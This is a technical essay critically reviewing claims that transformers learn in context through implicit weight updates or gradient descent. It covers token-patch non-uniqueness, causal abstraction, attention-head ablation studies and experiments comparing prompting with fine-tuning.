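In the ten-layer model that Dherin and colleagues used for their numerical check, the residual stream has 32 entries and the MLP's first matrix has 128 rows. A change $M$ to that matrix therefore has 4,096 entries. The equation $Mv = Ws$ imposes 128 conditions, one for each row, and leaves 3,968 entries free. If $M$ is a solution and $N$ is any matrix that sends $v$ to zero, then $M + N$ is also a solution.

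Dherin and colleagues call this wider family unnatural, since adding $N$ usually raises the rank and the choice of $N$ is arbitrary. Plenty of freedom remains among the rank-one solutions, however. They prove that a rank-one matrix solves the equation if and only if it has the form

$$M = \frac{(Ws)\,w^{\top}}{w\cdot v}$$

for some vector $w$ whose dot product with $v$ is not zero. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one vector, and since the matrix has to send $v$ to $Ws$, that vector must be $Ws$ (as long as $Ws$ itself is not zero). The row can point in almost any direction. The minimal token patch is the solution with $w = v$.

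The earlier two-dimensional example had the identity matrix for $W$, $v = (1,0)$ and $s = (0,1)$. Its minimal patch and the patch with $w = (1,1)$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both patches add $(0,1)$ to the result for the query $(1,0)$, as they should. For a token with $v = (0,1)$, the minimal patch adds nothing, while the other adds $(0,1)$. A patch with $w = (1,a)$ adds $(0,a)$, where $a$ can be any number. An exact match for one query therefore does not limit what the patch does to a different query.

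Adding $Ws$ to the MLP's first bias instead of changing the matrix also has the same effect, because $Wv + (b + Ws) = W(v+s) + b$. One can also put half of the correction in the matrix and half in the bias. The table applies these options to the three tokens from the earlier example and shows what the MLP's first multiplication and bias produce for each token, starting from a bias of zero.

| Token | Correct result, with the prompt | Minimal patch | Patch with $w=(1,1)$ | Bias change only | Half matrix, half bias |
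|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v=(1,0)$, $s=(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $v=(2,0)$, $s=(0,1)$ | $(2,1)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(2,1)$ | $(2,1.5)$ |
| $v=(0,1)$, $s=(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0,1.5)$ |

All four changes are exact for the token they were built for. For $v=(2,0)$, only the bias change gives the correct result, because the prompt happens to add the same shift as it did for the original token. For $v=(0,1)$, none of the four gives the correct result.

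The half-and-half change is also the smallest. The squares of its entries add up to $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, while those of the minimal token patch add up to 1. The minimal patch is the smallest change to $W$ alone, but a smaller change is possible when the bias can change too.

### The change can sit in different parts of the model

The simplest alternative leaves the MLP unchanged. If the attention layer has an output bias, adding $s$ to that bias turns $v$ into $v+s$. The MLP and the residual stream then both receive what they would have received with the prompt, so one vector replaces both the rank-one matrix and the final bias correction. This version plainly restates the prompt's effect, since it adds by hand what the prompt would have added. The version with the rank-one matrix looks more like learning, but it produces the same output.

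The location of the patch has little to do with where the prompt acts. GPT-J, for example, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so within a block the prompt has no effect on what the MLP computes. Yet in the update that Goldwaser and colleagues construct, the MLP's weights absorb the prompt's entire effect in that block.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a similar choice of updates. Suppose two experts are active, their outputs carry weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the total has to change by a vector $\delta$. The proof by Goldwaser and colleagues adds the same correction to both experts, which works because $0.6\,\delta + 0.4\,\delta = \delta$. Adding $2.5\,\delta$ to the expert with weight 0.4 and nothing to the other also works. Neither update is evidence that the prompt taught something to a particular expert.

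In Gemma, the scaling vector can absorb the part of the shift that bypasses the MLP, or most of that part can go into a weight matrix, as in the stable update. Goldwaser and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, which changes the same matrix and multiplies the whole scaling vector by one number. It performed about as well as the stable update but required a much larger change. Even the stable update involves an arbitrary choice. Normalization discards a vector's length, so infinitely many vectors give the same normalized output. The researchers choose one by keeping the length from the original run.

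There is the same freedom in choosing which blocks to patch, since patching only the last few is enough. Goldwaser and colleagues found that, with the stable update, starting at a later block, and so patching fewer blocks, made the matrix changes smaller and the scaling-vector changes larger. The scaling-vector changes were several orders of magnitude larger than the matrix changes, so starting in the early blocks gave the smallest overall change. A researcher who wanted to know which layers of Gemma learn from the prompt would therefore get a different answer for each starting block. Patching the last block alone gave less accurate results, but this doesn't show which layers learn, because the inaccuracy comes from limited numerical precision.

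Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that "infinitely many updates can enforce output equivalence" and give reasons for choosing the ones they use. They want rank-one patches because simple changes are easier to interpret. They spread the patches over many layers to keep the change in each one small. They prefer changing matrices to changing the scaling vector because a matrix patch affects only inputs along a particular direction, while a scaling change affects every input. These are good reasons to compute one patch instead of another, but they are not evidence about what the model does, because it performs the same computation on the prompt whichever patch a researcher prefers.

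### The smallest patch depends on the choice of coordinates

Dherin and colleagues respond to non-uniqueness by pointing out that only one change to $W$ has the smallest Frobenius norm. This is correct, but the norm depends on how the network is parameterized, and the same network can be parameterized in many ways. The calculation below is ours and applies to the simple block, without normalization or a residual stream.

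Take any invertible matrix $S$. Multiply the attention layer's output by $S$, so that $v$ becomes $Sv$ and $v+s$ becomes $S(v+s)$, and replace $W$ with $WS^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, since

$$(WS^{-1})\,S(v+s) = W(v+s).$$

The rewritten network gives the same output as the original for every text, with or without a prompt. In the rewritten network, though, the minimal token patch is

$$M' = \frac{(Ws)\,(Sv)^{\top}}{\|Sv\|^2}.$$

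This patch acts on $Sv$ instead of $v$, so we have to multiply it by $S$ to compare it with a patch in the original network:

$$M'S = \frac{(Ws)\,w^{\top}}{w\cdot v}, \qquad w = S^{\top}S\,v.$$

This is another of the rank-one solutions. It coincides with the original minimal patch only if $S^{\top}S\,v$ points along $v$.

In the two-dimensional example, let

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{\top}S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

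With $v = (1,0)$, this gives $w = (1,1)$, so the patch with $w = (1,1)$ is now the minimal one. We therefore have two networks that no test on text could tell apart, and their minimal patches act differently on other tokens. With a suitable $S$, every rank-one solution becomes the minimal patch of some equivalent network. (One can always find an $S$ for which $S^{\top}S\,v$ equals a given $w$ if $w \cdot v$ is positive, and if it is negative, replacing $w$ with $-w$ leaves the patch unchanged.)

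Normalization removes some of this freedom, because a block that rescales vectors to a fixed length gives different results if a change of coordinates stretches those vectors first. But the layer normalization formula that Innocenti and Achour use includes optional trainable factors, which multiply the normalized vector entry by entry just before it reaches $W$. Doubling one of these factors, along with any constant added to the same entry, and halving the matching column of $W$ leaves the block's function unchanged. The residual stream is not affected, because the rescaled vector goes only to the MLP.

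For example, let the normalized query be $(1,1)$ without the prompt and $(1,-1)$ with it, and let $W$ again be the identity. The minimal patch before and after the rescaling, with the second one translated back to the original coordinates, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1.6 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both patches make the MLP respond to $(1,1)$ as it would to $(1,-1)$. If another token's normalized vector is already $(1,-1)$, the original patch adds nothing to its result, but the patch from the rescaled network adds $(0,-1.2)$.

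A defender of the minimal patch could point out that ordinary gradient descent also depends on coordinates, since the original network and the rewritten one would take different steps if trained on the same data. However, those steps really happen, in whatever coordinates the weights are stored, and the two networks could end up behaving differently. An implicit update never happens, so the network's behavior gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Training might still favor some coordinates, for instance if it penalizes large weights. That could be a reason to take the minimal patch of a trained network more seriously, but it would need an argument about training, and the theorem also holds for untrained networks.

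### A block for which no patch exists

The rewriting is not completely automatic, because it does not work for every architecture. It fails for the block without trainable scaling, where changing the MLP's weights can move its output only a limited distance. The proof by Goldwaser and colleagues gives the limit. If the output has $d$ entries and the largest absolute entry of the fixed scaling vector is $m$, the scaled output has length at most $m\sqrt{d}$, so two outputs can be at most $2m\sqrt{d}$ apart. With four entries and a scaling vector of all ones, every output has length 2, and no two outputs are more than 4 apart. If a prompt shifts the residual stream by a vector of length 5, no change to this MLP's weights can reproduce the shift once the prompt is removed.

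The theorem therefore has real conditions and is not a tautology. The other conditions only rule out division by zero, and in their experiments Goldwaser and colleagues replaced any zero divisor with 1.

The failure does not help much against the objection, because it concerns how far certain parameters can move an output, which has little to do with learning from examples. In a block with a fixed scaling vector, attention would still carry information from the prompt to the query, and later blocks could still use it. If such a model learned in context, it would do so without an equivalent change to its MLP weights. The failure also depends on allowing only the MLP to change, because adding the shift to an output bias in the attention layer would reproduce the prompt's effect in such a block too.

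### The structure of the patch and the uses of an identity

Another reply is that a patch's particular form is informative, even though a patch nearly always exists. All rank-one solutions share the column $Ws$, which shows how the prompt changes the MLP's first multiplication for a given query, and the increments show this for each token. Goldwaser and colleagues think that writing the context as a weight difference lets researchers inspect how a prompt's meaning enters the weights.

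These quantities may well be worth studying, but they all follow from $W$, $v$ and $s$, which a researcher must already have to compute the patch. Any pattern that comes from the prompt is therefore already present in the shift. The patch can even obscure that pattern, because its size also depends on $v$. The Frobenius norm of the minimal patch is the length of $Ws$ divided by the length of $v$, so the same shift produces a patch twice as large when $v$ is half as long. In the taxi example, the \$3 fee is equivalent to a rate increase of \$1 per kilometer on a 3-kilometer trip and \$3 per kilometer on a 1-kilometer trip. Anyone using the patch's size to measure how much a model had learned would first have to correct for the length of $v$.

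An exact identity can also be useful without describing what happens inside a system. Electrical engineers often replace a network of batteries and resistors with one voltage source and one resistor that behave identically at a pair of terminals. Many different networks have the same equivalent, so engineers can learn little about the wiring from it. But once they have worked it out, they can use it to calculate the current through any resistor they connect to the terminals.

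The token patch is less useful than this because it is exact for only one query. Goldwaser and colleagues describe their framework as a descriptive lens, not a method for running models efficiently. They also warn that a patch computed for one token does not simply carry over as the model generates more text, because attention to the new tokens disrupts it. They see a possible engineering use in a "context compiler", a program that would take any architecture and compute valid updates automatically. Having many solutions would help such a program because it could, for instance, choose the update with the smallest rounding errors.

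### How the claims changed between versions

The 2026 version of Dherin and colleagues' *Learning without training* addresses some of these problems. The 2025 version covers a single transformer block and the first generated token, a setting it describes as a toy model. The 2026 version extends the proof to a stack of blocks and restates the theorem for blocks with a residual stream. The 2025 theorem states that the effect of the context corresponds to a rank-one update of the MLP's first matrix and a change to its last bias. The 2026 theorem states that a unique sequence of minimal token patches exists. The new name makes it clear that each patch belongs to one token, and the appendix describes the other rank-one solutions.

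The revision also changes the formula for the residual stream. In the 2025 version, the MLP received the attention layer's output without the query's own vector. Innocenti and Achour pointed out that a real block passes the sum of the two to the MLP, and the 2026 version includes the query's vector.

The explanatory claim has not become weaker to match. The 2025 abstract says this simple mechanism "may help explain" why language models can learn in context. The 2026 version, in its discussion of model editing, claims that rank-one updates "naturally arise as the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". The uniqueness theorem does not support that claim, because it identifies the smallest of many possible changes to a matrix, and Dherin and colleagues themselves say the model makes none of them.

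## What an equivalence must add to count as evidence of mechanism

Calling a weight change the mechanism of in-context learning requires a stronger kind of equivalence than the theorems provide.

### Same output, same function, same steps

The regression has examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a starting weight of 1. One step of gradient descent gives a weight of 1.5, so the answer for a query of 3 is 4.5. A program that always prints 4.5 gives the same answer for this query, but not for a query of 2, where the gradient descent step gives 3.

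The hand-built attention layer does much better. It computes the same function as the gradient step, giving the same answer for every query and every list of examples. But it does not go through the same steps as a training program, which works out the gradient, stores the new weight and multiplies each query by it. Instead of storing an updated weight, the attention layer scores the examples against the query and adds them up, repeating this for each new query.

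The token-patch identity establishes the same output on one input. A new patch can be computed for each query, but computing each patch begins with running the original model with the prompt, so matching every query this way doesn't show that the two computations have the same function. The program that prints 4.5 would also be right for every input if someone looked up each answer and edited the program before running it.

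The identity does match some internal values. At the query, each block's output is the same in both runs, and so is the result of the MLP's first multiplication. But one run computes these values using attention to the prompt, and the other uses altered weights in place of the prompt. An account of in-context learning has to explain how information from the prompt reaches the query and changes the answer, and this is where the two runs differ most.

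The papers that prove the theorems mostly acknowledge that equivalence does not establish mechanism. Dherin and colleagues call the version with altered weights a computation "never performed on the hardware", and they contrast their approach with work that traces what a network explicitly computes. Goldwaser and colleagues list the gap between equivalence and mechanism among their limitations.

Dherin and colleagues compare their viewpoint to the study of step-by-step optimization through continuous equations. Researchers often approximate gradient descent, which moves in discrete steps, by a smooth curve that solves a differential equation. Gradient descent doesn't follow the curve exactly, but researchers can solve the equation to predict roughly where it will go from a new starting point. The token patch can't be used to make such predictions, because nobody can compute it before running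 the model with the prompt.

### Rocks, automata and causal abstraction

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a physical system carries out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A rock's physical state is always changing slightly. If we label its state at noon "A", its state at 12:01 "B" and its state at 12:02 "A" again, the rock has gone through the sequence of a machine that alternates between A and B. David Chalmers replied that the match must also hold for inputs and states that did not occur. The labels describe only what the rock did, so they give no reason to expect that it would have followed the machine's rules if something had pushed it into a different state. Chalmers also required the system to have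 parts that correspond to the parts of the machine's state, with matching causal relations among them. A token patch is like the labels on the rock in that someone works it out afterward, for one run.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this kind of reply into a precise definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Requiring a network to match an algorithm down to every multiplication would be too strict, because there are many ways to implement gradient descent. Causal abstraction instead pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's internal state, and requires that changing one of those parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

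One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of items, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". For (circle, circle) and (star, moon) the answer is no, because the first pair matches and the second does not. A natural algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results.

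To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on that input and on another whose first pair does not match, such as (sun, tree). They then copy the part of the internal state that supposedly records the first pair's result from the second run into the first. The algorithm now has two "different" results to compare, so its answer changes to yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the two agree on that trial. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which they agree.

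Geiger and colleagues report that this search failed on a network trained for the task when researchers looked for the two results in particular neurons. It succeeded once they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each result could be spread over many neurons. So the outcome depends on which mappings between network and algorithm the researchers allow.

### Explanations that fit too easily

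Most interpretability studies allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, between a network's internal state and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task. The main assumption is that no layer loses information about the input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the internal state and rearrange it into the algorithm's variables. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer can lead to every output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it solves the task.

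Their experiments did not need the last assumption. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched randomly initialized models of every size with 100% accuracy, although a model with random weights cannot do the task.

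Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names not used to fit the mapping, apparently because the mapping had learned facts about particular names. The accuracy of linear mappings, by contrast, rose in step with the largest model's own ability during training, and came close to perfect only when that model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern makes the linear mapping look like the right one, but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

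Requiring the right response to interventions, as Chalmers's reply suggests, is therefore not enough unless something also limits the mapping. Even with strict limits, several explanations may remain possible. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well.

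Researchers trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible subnetwork, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate and found 45,543 consistent readings across the 85 subnetworks, an average of about 536 each. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

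As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large language models, though they think someone would have to show why it disappears. They did find 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

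The many weight changes that reproduce a prompt are a simple case of the same problem. The problem need not be fatal. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can pragmatically accept several explanations, as long as each makes good predictions or helps people control the system. On that view, the token patch should be judged by what it lets people predict or control.

### Four tests of the identity

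Evidence for a mechanism should include a prediction that was not built into the method. The prediction should hold for new queries but not in untrained models that cannot do the task. It should also match what happens when someone changes the model's internals.

To count as evidence of mechanism, an equivalence must add a prediction that was not built into it. The patch is the solution of an equation that sets the two outputs equal, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. A patch exists whether a model answers "green" or "blue" to a question about the color of the sky, and the theorem makes neither answer more likely. Dherin and colleagues do make one comparison that could have gone against them, between the implicit updates and the updates that real fine-tuning makes on the same examples. They present it as evidence that the updates follow the task and are not "mere algebraic coincidences".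 Other researchers have tested how closely prompting resembles gradient descent in language models.

A token patch can pass the test of transfer to new queries, although the theorem does not guarantee it. In the regression example, the patch for the query 3 changes the layer's weights from $[1, -1]$ to $[1.5, -1]$. With these weights, a query of 2 gives 3, the same output the attention layer gives with the examples in place, and the outputs match for every other query too. The patch transfers because it happens to contain the whole gradient step.

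Once the input has two coordinates, a patch computed for one query can fail on another. Suppose the gradient step adds $(0.5, 0.2)$ to the weights. The patch for the query $(1,0)$ contains only the part of the step along that query, $(0.5, 0)$. On the query $(0,1)$, the full step adds 0.2 to the answer, but this patch adds nothing. The identity holds exactly whether or not a patch works on other queries, so it doesn't show whether the patch does. A single weight change fitted to many queries is easier to test, because researchers can try it on queries they left out of the fitting.

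Sutter and colleagues could tell that their flexible mappings were too powerful because the mappings also worked on untrained networks with random weights. The identity does badly by this standard, since it also holds for random weights. Dherin and colleagues concede that at this level of generality there may be no task or meaningful learning to compare their gradient-descent version with.

The identity holds for a trained and an untrained model alike, so it cannot be what makes only one of them learn from a prompt. To explain that, we have to point to something that differs between the two models, just as we might point to a broken spring to explain why one clock has stopped and another keeps time. The laws of mechanics are part of the explanation of how a clock works, but they hold for both clocks and so don't explain why only one keeps time.

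*Response to intervention.* The shift has a causal meaning, because researchers measure it by removing the prompt and seeing how the attention output changes. Dherin and colleagues compare it to the interventions other interpretability researchers use, and say that the model does not compute it in any single run. The patch is even further from what the model computes, since it rewrites the shift as a change to weights that stay the same. No part of the model stores the patch, so researchers cannot delete it or copy it between runs to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

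Researchers can intervene on the model in other ways, for instance by switching off some of its attention heads. The shift and the patch then both change, and the new patch reproduces the damaged model's output as exactly as the old one reproduced the original's, even if the damaged model can no longer do the task. Because the identity holds under every intervention, the fact that it holds under a particular one is not evidence of mechanism.

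### What happens when researchers remove attention heads

Claims about particular attention heads take this risk. The best-known example concerns induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern. If a text has mentioned "Mrs. Dalloway" once, such a head helps predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs." appears.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, proposed that induction heads are behind much of in-context learning. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models with two or three layers and no MLPs, induction heads appeared during training at about the time that in-context learning improved, and removing them (ablation) made in-context learning worse.

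Oddly, ablating most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning by this measure. The researchers attributed this to tokens that can be predicted both from the earlier text and by ordinary means. If a model loses the ordinary means, the earlier text improves its predictions more, so the score rises. They also warned that heads do not make separate contributions that can simply be added up. For example, an MLP might draw on two heads and still work fairly well when only one is missing.

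In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim against a competing explanation. Other researchers had found heads whose outputs carry a function vector, a kind of task vector that represents the task the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

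They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each test prompt contained ten examples and a new input, and accuracy was the share of correct answers. They replaced the output of the chosen heads with its average over the tasks, so that the heads no longer carried information about any particular prompt. For comparison, they did the same to the same number of randomly chosen heads. They used some tasks to identify the function-vector heads and others to measure the effect of removing them.

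In the first test, removing either kind of head hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. But the top 2% of heads by each measure overlapped by 5–15% in five of the models, and in the other seven, where they didn't overlap, function-vector heads still tended to score high as induction heads. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, excluding from each group the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot.

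The older measure, which compares the 500th and 50th tokens, gave roughly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect, though the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different abilities and that this accounts for much of the disagreement with earlier work. Model size also matters, since in the smallest model the two kinds of head were about equally important for accuracy.

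The claim about induction heads was therefore partly wrong, at least for learning a task from a few examples in a larger model. Experiments could show this because the claim predicted that accuracy would fall when particular heads were missing. The two kinds of head may still be related, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

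Ablation is limited too, because it can show that a model needs certain heads without showing what they compute. A head that carries a representation of the task might have computed it from the examples by something like gradient descent, or it might have identified a task the model had learned in training. Removing the head would lower accuracy in either case.

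## Experiments that compare prompting with gradient descent

To check whether prompting resembles gradient descent, researchers put examples in a model's prompt, train a copy of the model on the same examples, and compare the results. Both procedures use the same text and usually improve performance on the same task, so some resemblance would appear whatever the prompt does inside the model. The value of these experiments therefore depends heavily on their controls.

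### Similarity scores in GPT models

Dai and colleagues tested their idea that prompting acts as implicit fine-tuning on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification datasets, most of them for judging the tone of a sentence, such as whether a review is positive. The prompt contained up to 32 examples. To compare prompting with fine-tuning, they trained only the matrices that produce the keys and values in attention, taking one gradient step per example in the order the examples appeared in the prompt.

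Prompting worked much better than this kind of fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of positive and negative sentences, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. Dai and colleagues also tested whether prompting fixes the same mistakes as fine-tuning. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. But a method that is usually right will fix most mistakes of any kind. On SST2, the smaller model with the prompt got 91.8% of these questions right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole dataset. The overlap was more notable on SST5, which has five grades from "terrible" to "great". With the prompt, the smaller model got 66.7% of these questions right there, but only 45.0% of the whole dataset.

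They then compared how the prompt and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer at the last token of each test question. The average cosine similarity between the two changes (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger. Between the prompt's change and a random change, it was about 0. In the smaller model, the attention weights with the prompt were also more similar to those of the fine-tuned model (0.442) than to those of the original model (0.338).

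These scores are weak evidence for gradient descent. A similarity of 0.2 is far above chance for vectors with many entries, but it corresponds to an angle of nearly 80 degrees. The baselines were random vectors and the model before fine-tuning. Two procedures that use the same examples could easily beat those baselines even if they had little else in common.

### Untrained models get similar scores

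Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the measurements on the smaller model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They found that the first measurement could make unrelated changes look alike, because Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting.

Suppose the original output is $(1,0,0)$, the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. Both new outputs have length 2, so rescaling them to length 1 gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0)$ and $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Subtracting the original output leaves $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0)$ and $(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which have a similarity of ¼. The rescaling halves the original vector in both cases, and this shared loss counts as agreement. When Deutch and colleagues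 left out the rescaling, the average similarity in the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. For attention weights, they compared the changes from the two procedures instead of the weights themselves, which depend largely on the model's original behavior.

They also added a much better control, the same network with random weights. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from something else. The table gives their scores on five of the datasets.

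| Dataset | Change in attention outputs, trained model | Same, untrained model | Change in attention weights, trained model | Same, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model did at least as well as the trained one on four of the five datasets, so these scores cannot be evidence that training taught the model to run gradient descent. One plausible source of the similarity is that both procedures feed the same words into the network, though Deutch and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

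The result for attention weights is less clear than their summary suggests. They write that untrained models score "at least as good as trained ones", but the trained model scores much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj. Prompting and fine-tuning seem to shift a trained model's attention in related ways on some tasks. This fits the gradient-descent explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which both procedures make the model attend to the words that matter for the task.

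### What a layer can know during a forward pass

Deutch and colleagues also point out that the two procedures move information through the network differently. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, a restriction they call layer causality. Ordinary gradient descent starts from the error at the model's output and works backward, so the change it makes to an early layer depends on all the later ones.

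Token patches respect this restriction, since each block's patch depends only on what reaches that block. This makes them unlike the updates from fine-tuning a whole model, which also depend on later blocks. For example, two models that share their first five blocks and differ afterward would have identical patches in those blocks, but their gradients there would generally differ.

Deutch and colleagues then tried a version of gradient descent that obeys layer causality. They converted each attention layer's output directly into a prediction for the next token and used the error of that prediction to update only that layer. Averaged over the six datasets, the similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The similarity fell on AGNews, a dataset of news stories classified by topic.

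This variant also scored higher than the untrained model on attention weights for all five datasets in the table, but the untrained scores came from ordinary gradient descent. The paper does not include the fair control, an untrained model with the layer-by-layer updates. The layer-by-layer updates were also much larger than the ordinary ones, which Deutch and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the gain. Their results are compatible with a looser link between prompting and gradient descent but do not establish one.

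### The order of examples and the choice of words

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that some transformer weights exist with which processing a prompt amounts to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that models pretrained on ordinary text work this way on any well-defined task. Von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built attention layer is an example of such weights, but their existence does not show that ordinary training produces them.

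Shen and colleagues tested whether prompting is equivalent to gradient descent in pretrained models, mainly using LLaMA-7B. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. If prompting is equivalent, order should make no difference there either. The researchers put eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than after gradient descent. They also varied more with prompting than after SGD or Adam, two common variants that can process examples in small batches and so can depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J behaved similarly.

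This rules out full-batch gradient descent as an exact account of prompting, but it is weaker evidence against training on the examples once in sequence, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the examples, checked the results every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order declined as training continued, so a single pass might have been more sensitive. The argument does not apply to token patches, because researchers compute them from a run with the prompt and so reproduce its sensitivity to order exactly.

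Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens in the prompted and fine-tuned models, using one to eight examples from each of four datasets. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. The same was true when they trained only one matrix in one layer, which they did in case a prompt acts on a small model inside the large one. They could not search every part of the network for such a model.

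However, fine-tuned models also had little in common with one another when the learning rate and the number of passes varied. The results of gradient descent depend on these settings, so a mismatch at a few of them does not rule out a match at others. Shen and colleagues tried four learning rates, and when a fine-tuned model did match the accuracy of prompting with a single example, the settings that achieved this differed between datasets.

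The difference in how much data the two methods need is harder to explain away. Fine-tuning on eight AGNews examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompted model may recognize the task and use what it has already learned. Their experiments are evidence against gradient descent as a general account of prompting, but they don't show what the right account is.

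They make a less convincing argument from the sparsity of von Oswald and colleagues' construction. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But rotating the coordinates would fill in the construction's zeros without changing what the layer computes, so counting zeros cannot show whether a trained model contains an equivalent layer.

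### Implicit updates and fine-tuning on regression

Dherin and colleagues compared the weight change equivalent to a prompt with the weight change made by fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression problems with two input coordinates, then gave it new problems. For each number of examples, they computed the token patch for a query. They also fine-tuned the MLP's first matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. As the number of examples grew, both methods reduced the error on the query similarly, and the researchers described the two weight changes as "highly aligned".

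The falling error shows that the model learns in the sense that it uses the examples. It does not distinguish gradient descent from other competent regression methods, which would also reduce the error. With two coordinates and no noise, two examples are normally enough to determine the function exactly.

The alignment of the weight changes needs more careful interpretation because the two matrices have similar structures. Both the token patch and the gradient for a single example are a column times a row. For the token patch, the column is $Ws$ and the row is the MLP's input for the query. For the gradient, the column is the error signal and the row is the MLP's input for the example. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is the cosine similarity of their columns times that of their rows.

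The rows can be similar for reasons unrelated to the task. If every MLP input has a large component in common, all the rows point in nearly the same direction. For example, $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a similarity of 0.98 although their second entries are opposite. The inputs in this experiment also vary in only two coordinates, while the MLP's input vectors have many more entries.

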